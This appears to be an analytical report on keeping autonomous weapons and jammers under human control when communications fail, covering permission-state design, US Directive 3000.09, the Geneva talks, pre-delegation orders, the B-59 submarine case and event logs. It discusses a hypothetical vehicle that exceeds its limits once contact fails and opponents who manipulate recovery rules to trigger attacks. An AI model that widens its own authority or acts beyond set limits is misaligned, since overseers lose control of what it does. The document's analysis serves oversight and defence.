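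The same caution applies to a drone at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that apparently had no antenna. The antenna may have been inside the body or broken off on impact. If the drone had none, nobody could have steered it by radio, but it could still have flown to coordinates that a person entered before launch or taken commands through an optical fibre. Investigators would need its software or logs to establish that it had chosen a target itself. This case is therefore weaker evidence of autonomous targeting than Kokhanovskyy's claim, which at least describes how the drones made their choice.

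### Permission states and how a machine regains them

A single lost-link behaviour is too crude because a machine can lose some of its information and keep the rest, such as when its satellite navigation fails but its camera still works. For finer control, designers can use permission states. A permission state is the set of actions a machine's software may carry out at a given moment without new human input. Legal authority stays with commanders and operators throughout.

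In another Modern War Institute article, from 2026, Oktenli considers how a machine should regain permissions it has lost. He describes a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it attacks. Commanders have cleared it to strike within set limits. Its data link drops, its navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures its camera, so the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link returns briefly, or a target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that single improvement restores full permission to attack. An opponent who can control the interference could then influence when the weapon fires.

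Oktenli's rule is to narrow a machine's permissions immediately and restore them slowly. Engineers use the same principle, called hysteresis, in a thermostat that switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. With one threshold for both, the heating would switch on and off constantly. A weapon with a single threshold might likewise keep gaining and losing permission to attack, which Oktenli calls permission flapping.

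The uncrewed boat could do this without any enemy. Suppose its software stops the jammer whenever the control link drops and restarts it whenever the link returns. Because the jammer itself cuts the link, the cycle would repeat all night, giving the operator only a few seconds of contact at a time. The software could avoid this by waiting for a new order from the operator before jamming that band again.

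Oktenli's proposal has four parts:

1. Designers list, for each type of action, what must be true before the machine may take it. The list might include a working sensor, a confirmed target, reliable navigation or an operator on the link.
2. If any mandatory condition fails, the machine loses that permission at once. It regains it only when good evidence has lasted for some time, when an independent source confirms it, when the operator gives new input, or through some combination of these.
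3. Each restored permission applies only to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation fix or the software version changes before the machine acts, the permission lapses.
4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, for instance with pulsed interference.

He does not set a waiting time, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition circling near civilians. In his other article, he adds that the mechanism enforcing permissions should sit outside the AI model, preferably anchored in separate hardware. An attacker who can shape a model's inputs can often change what the model treats as permitted.

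One objection is that an opponent who knows the rule will jam continuously to create an area where the weapons may not attack. Oktenli replies that the opponent is jamming anyway, and that full permission on poor evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would let each machine keep a set of useful actions under jamming. A weapon that may no longer attack could still navigate, track a target, relay data or go to a designated area. Weapons could also still attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed about them.

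Designers of automated vehicles have a similar idea. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes earlier work by Colwell and colleagues on a restricted operational domain. If damage shortens a sensor's range, the vehicle can keep driving, but only in conditions its remaining sensors can handle. The uncrewed boat might similarly be allowed to steer, record and send short reports, but not to jam any band that the patrol ship uses.

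The floor makes jamming less rewarding, but a target that the weapon may attack only with outside confirmation is still safe for as long as the jamming lasts. Commanders have to accept this if they adopt the rule. Slow recovery also lets the opponent protect the target with less jamming. If a weapon needs 60 seconds of clean evidence before it may attack again, one second of jamming in every minute is enough to block its attacks indefinitely. Oktenli notes that intermittent interference can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. His alternatives of independent confirmation and new operator input are therefore essential, because an opponent could easily suppress a weapon that relied only on elapsed time.

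Crews will also resent a recovery rule that is too strict. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing the authority of AI systems, warns that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have an incentive to hide faults rather than correct them. It proposes restoring authority in four stages: a person confirms every consequential output, the system completes a supervised trial, auditors check that the cause has been fixed, and a system whose authority was revoked is certified again. This process would take too long for a weapon in flight, but a navy could use something similar between voyages after a jammer had cut its own ship's communications.

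Oktenli offers an argument but no test results. The argument is persuasive because the failure he describes follows directly from how thresholds work, and the boat example requires only a jammer and a badly written rule. Only testing can show whether his remedy would work against a skilled opponent.

### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced an edition that explicitly addressed lost communications, and the change matters to anyone who still relies on the old text.

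Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers of such weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that the weapons would not start choosing and attacking new targets when communications degraded or failed. The 2023 edition does not contain that rule.

The definitions preserve some of the protection. A weapon now counts as semi-autonomous only if its makers intend it to attack nothing but targets that an operator has selected. That status exempts it from senior review only if it has no mode in which they intend it to work autonomously. A drone designed to pick its own targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it would normally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. But the explicit instruction to design for a broken link is gone.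 The new wording depends on the makers' intent rather than on what the weapon would actually do when the link failed, which the old rule addressed.

Both editions also require weapons to complete an attack within a time frame consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. The 2023 edition adds a geographic area and other relevant limits. If a weapon can't stay within these limits, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. Without a link it can't get that input, so it must end the attack. But losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to stop. A drone that is still inside its permitted area and time may carry on without contact, which in effect makes it a "continue an approved task" machine. How much it may do on its own then depends on how tightly the commander set those limits.

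The directive also has a timing test: an operator-supervised weapon must let its operators stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Such weapons need no senior review when they engage objects rather than people to defend a crewed ship or base against a mass or time-critical attack. In 2012, this exemption covered crewed installations and weapons aboard crewed platforms. The 2023 edition extends it to networked defences, where the weapon may be somewhere other than the base it protects, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An operator aboard the patrol ship can supervise its gun by cable, but supervising a distant weapon depends on a link that can fail.

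Officials and critics agreed that the revision was modest. Breaking Defense (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, calling it "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that it did not radically change the earlier policy and considered it an inadequate response to the risks. Both descriptions are fair to the directive as a whole, but they could lead a reader to miss what happened to the rule on lost communications.

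#### Machines that cut communications

The 2023 text keeps the 2012 provision that exempts jammers from senior review, although it no longer names electronic attack as an example. The exemption covers only weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force. Jamming a drone's radio still fits that wording, but a single system that both jammed drones and shot at them would not qualify under it.

The directive treats the machines in the previous section quite differently from a drone that chooses its own targets:

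| Machine | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Drone that chooses its own targets to attack | Covered, with senior review before development and before fielding |
| Jammer that blocks drones' radio links | Covered if it counts as a weapon system, but exempt from senior review |
| Cyber-defence software that isolates a headquarters | Excluded as a cyberspace capability |
| Software that manages network routes or addresses | Excluded because it is not a weapon system |

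The directive may not cover the uncrewed boat. It excludes unarmed platforms, and a boat that carries only a jammer is unarmed unless the jammer counts as a weapon. The directive covers non-kinetic force, which supports counting the jammer as a weapon, but a programme office that wanted less paperwork could argue that it isn't one.

These distinctions make sense for preventing a machine from killing the wrong person, but they are poorly suited to preventing it from cutting off its own commanders' communications, because the systems most likely to do that receive the least scrutiny. A jammer must still pass testing and a legal review, but neither necessarily covers whether the captain can still call headquarters.

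Those remaining checks are also getting faster. The September 2026 memo on counter-drone systems calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A new radio aboard the ship could be such a change, but it would prompt a new review only if somebody noticed that it shares a band with the jammer. Vincent (2026) reported a corrected copy of the memo on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so planners should work from that version.

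### The order to update the directive

Section 3 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the directive to be updated within 90 days and also requires an annual review. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline for the update is 3 September.

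The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the adoption of AI, and EPIC, a privacy group, thinks it supports civil liberties in name only. But the memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a machine that has lost its link. If the Pentagon carried this definition into the directive, reviewers would have grounds to ask how a weapon remains controllable during an outage, or what limits apply when it doesn't. The memorandum also requires the update to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. A rule about machines that cut the chain of command's own communications would fit under that requirement, although the memorandum does not mention the problem.

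*Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article published in the Washington Examiner the week of the deadline, urged the Pentagon to build human control into the systems themselves instead of only redefining terms. No updated directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the Pentagon may have a revision it has not released. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a 30 November memo that schedules the creation of a new command for drones and other autonomous systems. The command is to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027. Her report does not mention a revised directive. For now, designers outside the government have only the 2023 text to work from.

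### The Geneva talks

International rules are further off. The UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), a group of government experts will write the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

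The word "elaborating" was a compromise. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had called for formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and any of them could have blocked it because the convention works by consensus.

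A US working paper of 4 November proposed five more years of talks towards a non-binding instrument, according to *Banner Brief*, a Banner and Backbone newsletter that compiles press reports of the conference. Washington holds that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. It argues that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create one set of rules for the countries that ratify it and another for those that don't. It also says that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians.

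Supporters of a treaty object to leaving decisions about life and death to an algorithm. The International Committee of the Red Cross worries that autonomous weapons cannot recognise wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law protects. It wants a ban on weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrictions on the rest. Human Rights Watch has warned that nobody may be accountable when an attack goes wrong. Brazil's ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, while the Americans drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

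The dispute over speed is the easiest to judge. Voluntary rules can change faster, as the Pentagon showed in 2023 when it dropped its rule on lost communications without consulting anyone. Whether that speed is an advantage depends on which rule changes. The American claim about civilians is harder to assess, because the newsletter found no test data supporting it in the coverage. The argument about separate legal regimes is sound but incomplete. The newsletter points out that the United States never ratified the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, yet gradually stopped deploying them and reduced its stockpile.

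Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and cited an October UN resolution in which 163 states had asked for negotiations. Even a binding instrument might not help the patrol ship much, because the mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons. The instrument could restrict the armed drone but leave out the jammer that cut off the captain.

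## Deciding what commanders on the spot may do without contact

Limits on the machines solve only part of the patrol ship's problem. While the satellite link is down, the captain also has to decide whether to fire, withdraw or switch off the jammer, and nobody ashore can help. Armed forces prepare commanders for this with mission command and pre-delegation.

### Mission command and pre-delegation

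Under mission command, a superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the idea goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army, and NATO has made it its overall philosophy of command. The paper quotes the Australian Defence Force's 2024 doctrine, in which the superior starts with a "commander's intent", a short statement of the operation's purpose, broad method and end state. Orders then follow the principle of "what not how", and subordinates have a duty to use their initiative to reach the end state within that intent. The doctrine calls this disciplined initiative. It depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and a willingness to accept risk.

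Forces that use the term "mission command" don't all mean the same thing by it. Hepworth and colleagues compare lists of its principles from NATO and five countries. Mutual trust appears on five of the six lists, but disciplined initiative is on only three (those of Australia, the United States and Canada). A captain lent to an allied fleet should therefore ask how much initiative the admiral expects.

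For the patrol ship, the intent might be "watch the boundary and protect the ship without starting a fight". On most nights that is enough guidance, and the captain can work out from it that chasing a drone across the boundary would be a bad idea. But suppose a crewed boat on the other side is launching the drones. Firing at the boat might protect the ship but might also start a fight, so the captain can't tell from the intent whether to fire.

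Pre-delegation covers decisions of this kind. A superior gives a subordinate authority in advance, to use if the subordinate can't reach anyone. Pre-delegation is stricter than mission command because the superior specifies the act, the conditions for it and the time limit. It can also give the subordinate more power, since it can allow acts that would otherwise need approval.

### Writing the order for lost contact

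An order for lost contact needs six parts. The version below is for the patrol-ship captain, and its figures are only illustrative.

| Part | Order to the captain |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Protect the ship and crew, avoid widening the incident, and tell headquarters what has happened as soon as you can |
| Activating event | Headquarters has acknowledged nothing for 10 minutes, and a relay through the second patrol boat has also failed |
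| Permitted actions | Leave your station; move anywhere on your own side of the boundary; speak to the opposing side on open radio; keep jamming and shooting down drones that threaten the ship |
| Forbidden actions | Crossing the boundary; firing at a crewed vessel or aircraft unless it is attacking the ship; jamming the marine distress channel |
| Expiry | Six hours after activation. Then withdraw to the agreed meeting point and keep trying to report. Self-defence remains allowed |
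| When contact returns | Report what you have done, read all waiting orders, and stop using this authority unless headquarters renews it |

Headquarters would normally decide whether the ship leaves its station and who talks to the opposing side. The order temporarily gives the captain authority over both decisions.

The event that activates the order has to be something the captain can observe aboard. "When headquarters is out of action" would be useless, because the captain can't tell a bombed headquarters from a blocked link. Activation also has to be safe even if an opponent causes it, because anyone with a strong enough jammer can produce ten minutes of silence. The order therefore does not allow any new use of weapons merely because contact has failed.

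The order expires after six hours because headquarters wrote it for the situation that evening, which may have changed by midnight. Without a fallback, the ship would then be unable to act, so the order names a place to go. The instructions for restored contact matter because old and new orders may arrive together. The captain should read them all and follow the latest. If drones are attacking at that moment, the gun crew can keep firing while somebody else reports.

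#### Who may switch off the jammer

The captain needs authority over the jammer from the first minute, so this clause shouldn't wait for the activating event. A workable version would be:

- The captain may pause the jammer in order to report. If the captain is injured or doesn't answer within 30 seconds, the senior officer on the bridge may do so.
- The officer at the console carries out the pause but does not start one alone, because that officer may not know what the gun crew is facing.
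- Nobody ashore has to approve, since the request would have to travel over the link that the jammer is blocking.

The jammer's permission state has to match the order, or its software could resume jamming in the middle of the report.

Whether the captain can pause the jammer depends on how far away the nearest drone is. Suppose the terminal takes 90 seconds to find the satellite again and 30 seconds to send a prepared message. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 2.4 kilometres in those two minutes. If the captain wants the jammer back on before any drone comes within 1.5 kilometres, the nearest drone must be at least 3.9 kilometres away when the pause begins. If the jammer is set to start when a drone is 5 kilometres away and only one is approaching, the captain has 55 seconds to begin the pause. Several drones arriving at intervals might leave no time to pause at all.

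The crew would find it easier to report before the jamming starts. If they detect the drones at 10 kilometres, they have 250 seconds of working satellite link. The ship's standing orders should tell them to send a first report in that time, even if they know little.

### Wide or narrow authority

A wider version of the order would let the captain fire at the crewed boat that is launching the drones. This could save the ship from being lost while its captain waits for permission. It could also turn a misunderstanding into a war if the boat belongs to a neutral coastguard.

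A rough calculation helps to compare these risks. Suppose that holding fire would certainly lose the ship if the boat is hostile, and that firing at a neutral boat would be 50 times worse than losing the ship. If *p* is the chance that the captain has misidentified the boat, then firing is the better choice only when:

(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 50

This gives *p* < 1/51, so the captain would have to be right more than 98% of the time. If a mistake were only as bad as losing the ship, being right more than half the time would be enough. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the calculation explains why a government may let a captain shoot down drones freely while keeping for itself the decision to fire at people.

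Giving a captain wide authority makes more sense when an attack could succeed within minutes, contact could be lost for hours, and the captain can see everything needed for the decision. Narrow authority makes more sense when the decision depends on facts only the capital has. For example, a captain who sees a boat launching drones can't know that diplomats agreed an hour ago to withdraw it.

The risk of deliberate jamming can be a reason either to expand or to restrict a captain's authority to fire without contact. An opponent who wants to win a battle benefits if the ship cannot act once it is cut off, while one who wants an excuse for a battle benefits if a nervous captain is then free to shoot. Planners need to judge which kind of opponent they face, and this may change during a crisis.

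They can also mix the two. The order above gives commanders wide authority over self-defence, movement and talking to the other side, where mistakes do little harm or are easy to correct, and narrow authority to fire at crewed vessels.

### Submarine B-59, October 1962

The best-known case of a commander acting without contact comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left their base near Murmansk for Cuba. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that each carried one nuclear torpedo, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and that the US Navy did not know about the torpedoes. On 22 October, President Kennedy announced a naval quarantine of Cuba, and American ships and aircraft began hunting the submarines.

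#### What the crew could hear

The submarines reported directly to the naval staff in Moscow, and *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) describes how badly this worked. To receive messages, a submarine had to rise to periscope depth and raise an antenna at a fixed time each day. That time was midnight in Moscow but four in the afternoon near Cuba, when American aircraft could easily see the submarine. The crew of at least one submarine asked Moscow to move the broadcast to after dark, without success. Sending messages was even harder, and the captain of another submarine, B-36, recalled needing 48 attempts to get one report through.

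Moscow also sent the crews little news. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was aboard B-59. In *Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a talk he gave 35 years later, Arkhipov (1997) said that the submariners followed events through snatches of American public radio. They gathered that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been on the verge of war.

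In a message for the Soviet government, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained how American forces would tell submarines to surface (Rusk, 1962, *Telegram 987 to Moscow, October 24*). They would drop four or five harmless explosive charges, perhaps with a sonar signal meaning "rise to surface", and the submarine should then come up heading east. The hotline between Washington and Moscow did not yet exist.

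Historians disagree about whether this procedure reached the submarines. In a 2002 book, Peter Huchthausen, a former US naval officer, says that Moscow relayed it on 25 October. Drent accepts that B-59's captain had received it, though he notes that Huchthausen's book contains a lot of imagined dialogue. But the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute in Washington, reports that in later interviews the Soviet commanders said they never got it. Its chronology also gives 25 October, but it cites Huchthausen, so it isn't independent confirmation. The commanders' denial seems at least as strong as Huchthausen's account, although they had reason to make their position look as difficult as possible.

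American destroyers found B-59 underwater on the afternoon of 27 October. Their logs, summarised by the National Security Archive, show that USS Beale dropped practice depth charges at 16:59 and got no response. USS Cony dropped five hand grenades half an hour later. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, recalled in the Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov* that it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were almost flat, most compartments were at 45 to 50°C, and men were fainting from the bad air. The crew could hear explosions and propellers, but the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow to ask what they meant. B-59 surfaced at about 20:50.

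#### The reported argument aboard

Three Soviet officers described how close Savitsky came to using the nuclear torpedo, and their accounts do not fit together.

| | Orlov | Ketov | Arkhipov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where he was | Aboard B-59 | Commanding another submarine, B-4 | On B-59's conning tower with Savitsky |
| When the danger came | Before surfacing | After surfacing | After surfacing |
| What caused it | An explosion stronger than the earlier ones | Aggressive American actions that Savitsky took for an attack | Low-flying aircraft with searchlights and cannon fire |
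| What Savitsky did | Ordered an officer to make the nuclear torpedo ready | Called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo | Could give no orders, because the lights had blinded him |
| What ended it | He calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced | Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back | He recovered his sight and saw that the plane was firing past the submarine |

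The National Security Archive (2022) reports Ryurik Ketov's claim that a signalling officer and his equipment happened to be blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. In Ketov's version, Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Arkhipov was the only eyewitness from the tower to speak in public, but he said nothing about a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He was angry with the journalist who had revealed the story, and accused the press of trying to defame the navy's leaders. The National Security Archive treats his talk as implicit confirmation of the incident. It notes that Ketov, Orlov and two other officers of B-59 all say Savitsky called for the torpedo, but that none of them witnessed the exchange on the tower. The commanders' report from December 1962 does not mention any such incident. According to Burr and Blanton,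 the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order.

Even the gunfire is disputed. Arkhipov counted more than 300 shells, and a Soviet report published by the National Security Archive gives about the same number. Drent says the strafing story is not credible, because the Tracker aircraft involved had no guns. But Arkhipov also listed Neptune patrol aircraft at the scene, which Drent's argument doesn't cover. The Soviet report probably relies on what the submariners said, so it adds little to Arkhipov's account.

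The sources also disagree about what authority Savitsky had. A Russian account that Drent finds more believable than Huchthausen's says that only the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive reports spoken instructions to use it if the Americans attacked and holed the submarine, which would have been pre-delegation. On a third submarine, B-130, a security officer reportedly told the captain that nobody could arm the torpedo without permission from headquarters. Popular retellings such as The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020) suggest that two officers' approval would normally have been enough, but that Arkhipov's presence meant a third had to agree. Neither Orlov's account nor Arkhipov's mentions such a rule.

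Most likely, Savitsky called for the torpedo in anger or panic and Arkhipov helped to calm him. The exact moment, the words and the rules remain uncertain.

#### What the case can and cannot show

Arkhipov himself identified the weakness in the written orders, which allowed conventional weapons on command from the navy's chief or in case of an armed attack on the submarine. Without that command, whether a captain could respond to cannon fire alongside the hull depended on whether it counted as an attack. Arkhipov added that a captain who had dived at the first shots would never have learned that the plane was aiming past him.

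This suggests three additions to the patrol ship's order. The order should define an attack by things the crew can observe, such as a hit on the ship or a boat that keeps firing after a radio warning. It should name a second officer whom the captain must consult, if there is time, before firing at people. It should also require the captain to confirm before sailing that the crew has the other side's signals and recognises them, because Rusk's telegram could not help anyone who had not received it.

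Arkhipov's case can't show that local judgment is generally reliable. American forces brought three of the four submarines to the surface, and none fired. But if each encounter had carried a one-in-five chance of a nuclear launch, all three would still have ended peacefully about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). People also know about Arkhipov because the crisis ended well. And it is unclear how much of the outcome was due to his judgment, the blocked stairway, or whatever rules and safeguards applied to the torpedo.

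The main danger on the Soviet submarines may have been an accident. Orlov thought that an accident among exhausted men and failing machines was more likely than a deliberate launch, and the naval historian Joseph Bouchard agreed, according to Burr and Blanton. But Savranskaya (2005) concludes in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that the conditions on board may have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

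### Does mission command work for machines?

Hepworth and colleagues propose that a machine, like a captain out of contact, could act on a commander's stated purpose. They call this "meaningful human command" and want it to replace "meaningful human control", the common demand that a person be able to oversee a machine and intervene. They argue that such control needs a steady link, which an opponent can jam, and that it slows systems that armed forces want for their speed. Under their proposal, a human commander sets the purpose and limits, the machine decides how to carry out the task, and people remain responsible through the chain of command.

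In one fictional example, an uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks the middle one for speed and cover. The commander orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and to send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the travel time.

1. The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2–3%, which is within its limit.
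2. A fallen tree blocks the way. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle asks the commander.
3. The message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted the soldier saved, hidden and not delayed.
4. The commander receives the message partway through the detour and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should. The vehicle exceeded its limit by only 48 seconds on a 40-minute journey, and most commanders would probably be pleased. But the vehicle widened its own authority because contact had failed, which reverses Oktenli's rule of narrowing a weapon's permissions when a condition fails. Hepworth and colleagues also say their proposal applies to all AI-enabled military systems, but the same behaviour would be dangerous in the patrol ship's armed drone, because an opponent could jam the link to loosen the drone's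 limits.

#### Encoded limits and shared purpose

The main objection is that a machine can follow limits without understanding why a commander set them. A human driver knows without being told that the journey is pointless if the soldier dies, but an autonomous vehicle weighs only what its designers and commander have encoded. Its behaviour can also be misleading. In an example from Hepworth and colleagues, a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant may seem loyal when a quirk in its software has given too much weight to familiar data.

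Hepworth and colleagues accept part of the objection. In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He answered no for mutual trust, yes for risk acceptance, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues agree with him about trust but change all four mixed answers to yes, with qualifications for shared understanding and disciplined initiative. They think a machine needs only a working model of the mission, and the commander needs only well-founded confidence in how it will behave.

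Their evidence for the change is their invented story of the ground vehicle, which understands its orders only because they wrote that it does. They also admit that researchers have neither defined nor measured understanding in machines. So the new ratings describe a goal for engineers more than a demonstrated ability of existing machines.

Shared purpose didn't make Savitsky reliable. He knew that his country didn't want a nuclear war, and by most accounts he still called for the torpedo. A machine would not have been exhausted, furious or half-blind, but it might not have done what Arkhipov reportedly did. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov realised that what seemed to be an attack was a signal. A machine could do the same only if its designers had prepared it to recognise that signal or to generalise to it, and nobody would know in advance whether they had succeeded.

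The patrol ship's jammer raises a simpler version of the problem. Its designers built it to keep drones away. The captain understands that this is a means of protecting the ship and avoiding a war, and may stop jamming for two minutes to send a report that could prevent one. Designers could add "let the captain report" to the jammer's goals, but it would still not stop for a purpose nobody had written down, such as clearing the band for a nearby ship's distress call.

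For now, pre-delegation suits machines better than mission command does. A machine can follow a list of permitted and forbidden actions that takes effect after a specified event and expires at a specified time, and testers can check whether it does. The ground vehicle's commander could have avoided the difficulty by adding, "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10%." The vehicle would then have taken the same detour with the commander's authority.

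## Getting an explanation to superiors and outside commanders

The lost-contact order requires the patrol ship's captain to report as soon as possible, but pausing the jammer may restore the ship's satellite link for only half a minute, so the captain has to know in advance what to send.

### A first report in 28 seconds

A first report should cover seven things: who is reporting, the time, what happened, whether a person or a machine acted, whether the action continues, what the commander intends, and when the next report is due. The fourth is easy to leave out because people usually assume that somebody ordered whatever happened. But a gun that fired by itself might do so again against everyone's wishes, so headquarters needs to know. The captain could send:

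> PATROL 12. 14 MAY 2214 UTC. DRONES APPROACHED SHIP. JAMMER AUTO-STARTED 2206. I ORDERED GUN TO FIRE AT 2 DRONES 2211. NO FIRE AT CREWED CRAFT. FIRING OVER. I PAUSED JAMMER TO SEND THIS, RESTARTS 2215. MY SATELLITE LINK WILL FAIL THEN. HOLDING STATION, OWN SIDE OF BOUNDARY. NEXT REPORT 2245. END

Suppose the link carries only 75 bits per second, a rate that military shortwave radios use in very poor conditions. Basic text needs 7 bits per character, so a report of 300 characters takes:

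300 × 7 ÷ 75 = 28 seconds

The captain's report has 295 characters and just fits. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits and would take about 30 hours to send, so the captain can't send a picture of the drones, while the opposing commander already has video of the gun firing. The captain can't phone either, because even heavily compressed speech needs several hundred bits per second. If the agreed emergency number accepts only voice calls, the captain can't use it on this link.

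The word END matters because a link can fail partway through a message. If the link failed after 9.6 seconds, headquarters would receive only "I ORDERED GUN TO FIRE AT". Staff should treat any report without an end mark as incomplete. They should also note from the sentence about the satellite link that they can expect silence until 22:45, and why.

A coded form could fit the same seven answers into 60 characters and take less than six seconds. Headquarters would have the key to the codes, but an opposing commander probably would not, so the message to that commander should be in plain language. It should also leave out that the ship is about to lose contact with its headquarters. For example, the captain could send: "We fired at two uncrewed drones at 22:11 UTC. We have not fired at any crewed vessel. We are staying on our side of the boundary and will send another message at 22:45."

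### Authentication and late delivery

Headquarters has to check that the report comes from the ship. The usual method is a message authentication code, a short number that the terminal calculates from the text and a secret key. Headquarters holds the same key and repeats the calculation. If the results match, somebody with the key wrote the message and nobody has altered it since. A 128-bit code adds 1.7 seconds to the transmission. A match doesn't prove that the captain is right about what happened, or that nobody has captured the ship and its key.

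A shared key works badly between opponents, because either side could forge a message and claim that the other had sent it. A digital signature avoids this. The ship signs with a private key that only it holds, and the opposing commander checks the signature with a public key, which can't be used to create one. The two sides have to exchange public keys before the crisis.

An authentic message can still mislead if it arrives late. Many networks use store-and-forward delivery, in which each relay keeps a message until the next link opens. Suppose the second patrol boat accepts the captain's report at 22:14 but can't pass it on until 01:30. By then the drones have returned and the ship is firing again. A watch officer who reads "FIRING OVER" as current will tell the admiral that the fight has ended.

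Time stamps prevent this mistake if they show when the event happened, when the captain wrote the report and when headquarters received it. All three should use UTC, since a fleet may work across several time zones. The captain promises another report at 22:45, so staff should treat this one as out of date after that. If reports arrive out of order, the one with the highest serial number is the latest. The authentication code has to cover the time and serial number as well as the text, or an opponent could record tonight's report and replay it tomorrow under a new date.

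Store-and-forward delivery also makes acknowledgements ambiguous, because the relay and later a server at headquarters may each confirm receipt before any person has read the message. The captain's authority to act alone begins after ten minutes without an acknowledgement from headquarters. The order granting this authority should specify that the acknowledgement must come from a watch officer. Otherwise, an automatic receipt from an unattended server would stop the ten-minute count.

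### When nobody aboard knows why the machine acted

The captain's report is easy to write because the drones were visible and the cause was obvious. Suppose instead that the jammer starts at 22:06 with nothing in sight. The officer at the console can see which frequencies it is transmitting on, but not what triggered it.

If the jammer uses machine learning, nobody may be able to explain why it cut communications. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it in principle but lack the training or the time, for example because it has too many connections to examine or its makers retrain it before anyone finishes a review. It is opaque in principle if nobody can understand it, including its developers. They think almost all systems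 trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

The captain should then report only what the crew observed: "JAMMER AUTO-STARTED 2206. NO DRONES SEEN. CAUSE UNKNOWN." Even with the cause unknown, headquarters can act on this report by asking other ships whether they detected a signal. A guess sent as fact would discourage staff from looking further.

#### What a protected event log should record

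Investigators can learn more later if an event log records the jammer's actions. The log should use one clock for every entry and contain at least the following:

| Entry | What it can establish later |
|---|---|
| Raw radio signals around the moment the jammer started | Whether any drone signal was present |
| Software version, settings and permission state | Whether the jammer was running approved software within its limits |
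| Each command from the software, with frequency and power | Whether the jamming covered the satellite terminal's band |
| Each key press at the console, with the user's name | Whether a person started, changed or stopped the jamming |
| State of each communication link | Whether the ship lost contact before or after the jamming began |

The raw signals are the most useful entry, but they take up the most storage. Recording 20 megahertz of the spectrum fills about 80 megabytes a second, or nearly 300 gigabytes an hour. A practical recorder would continuously overwrite old data and permanently save only the minute before and the minute after each start, which takes about 10 gigabytes per start.

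With that recording and the exact software version, engineers can replay the incident ashore. If the simulated jammer starts again, they can remove one signal at a time until it doesn't. They might find that a fishing boat's radio set it off. This identifies the input that triggered the jamming, even though nobody can say why the software reacted that way. The method fails if the jammer has been learning at sea and the log has not recorded the changes. Wood and Rebera mention systems that can rewrite their own programs, which leave people unable to tell afterwards what code was running.

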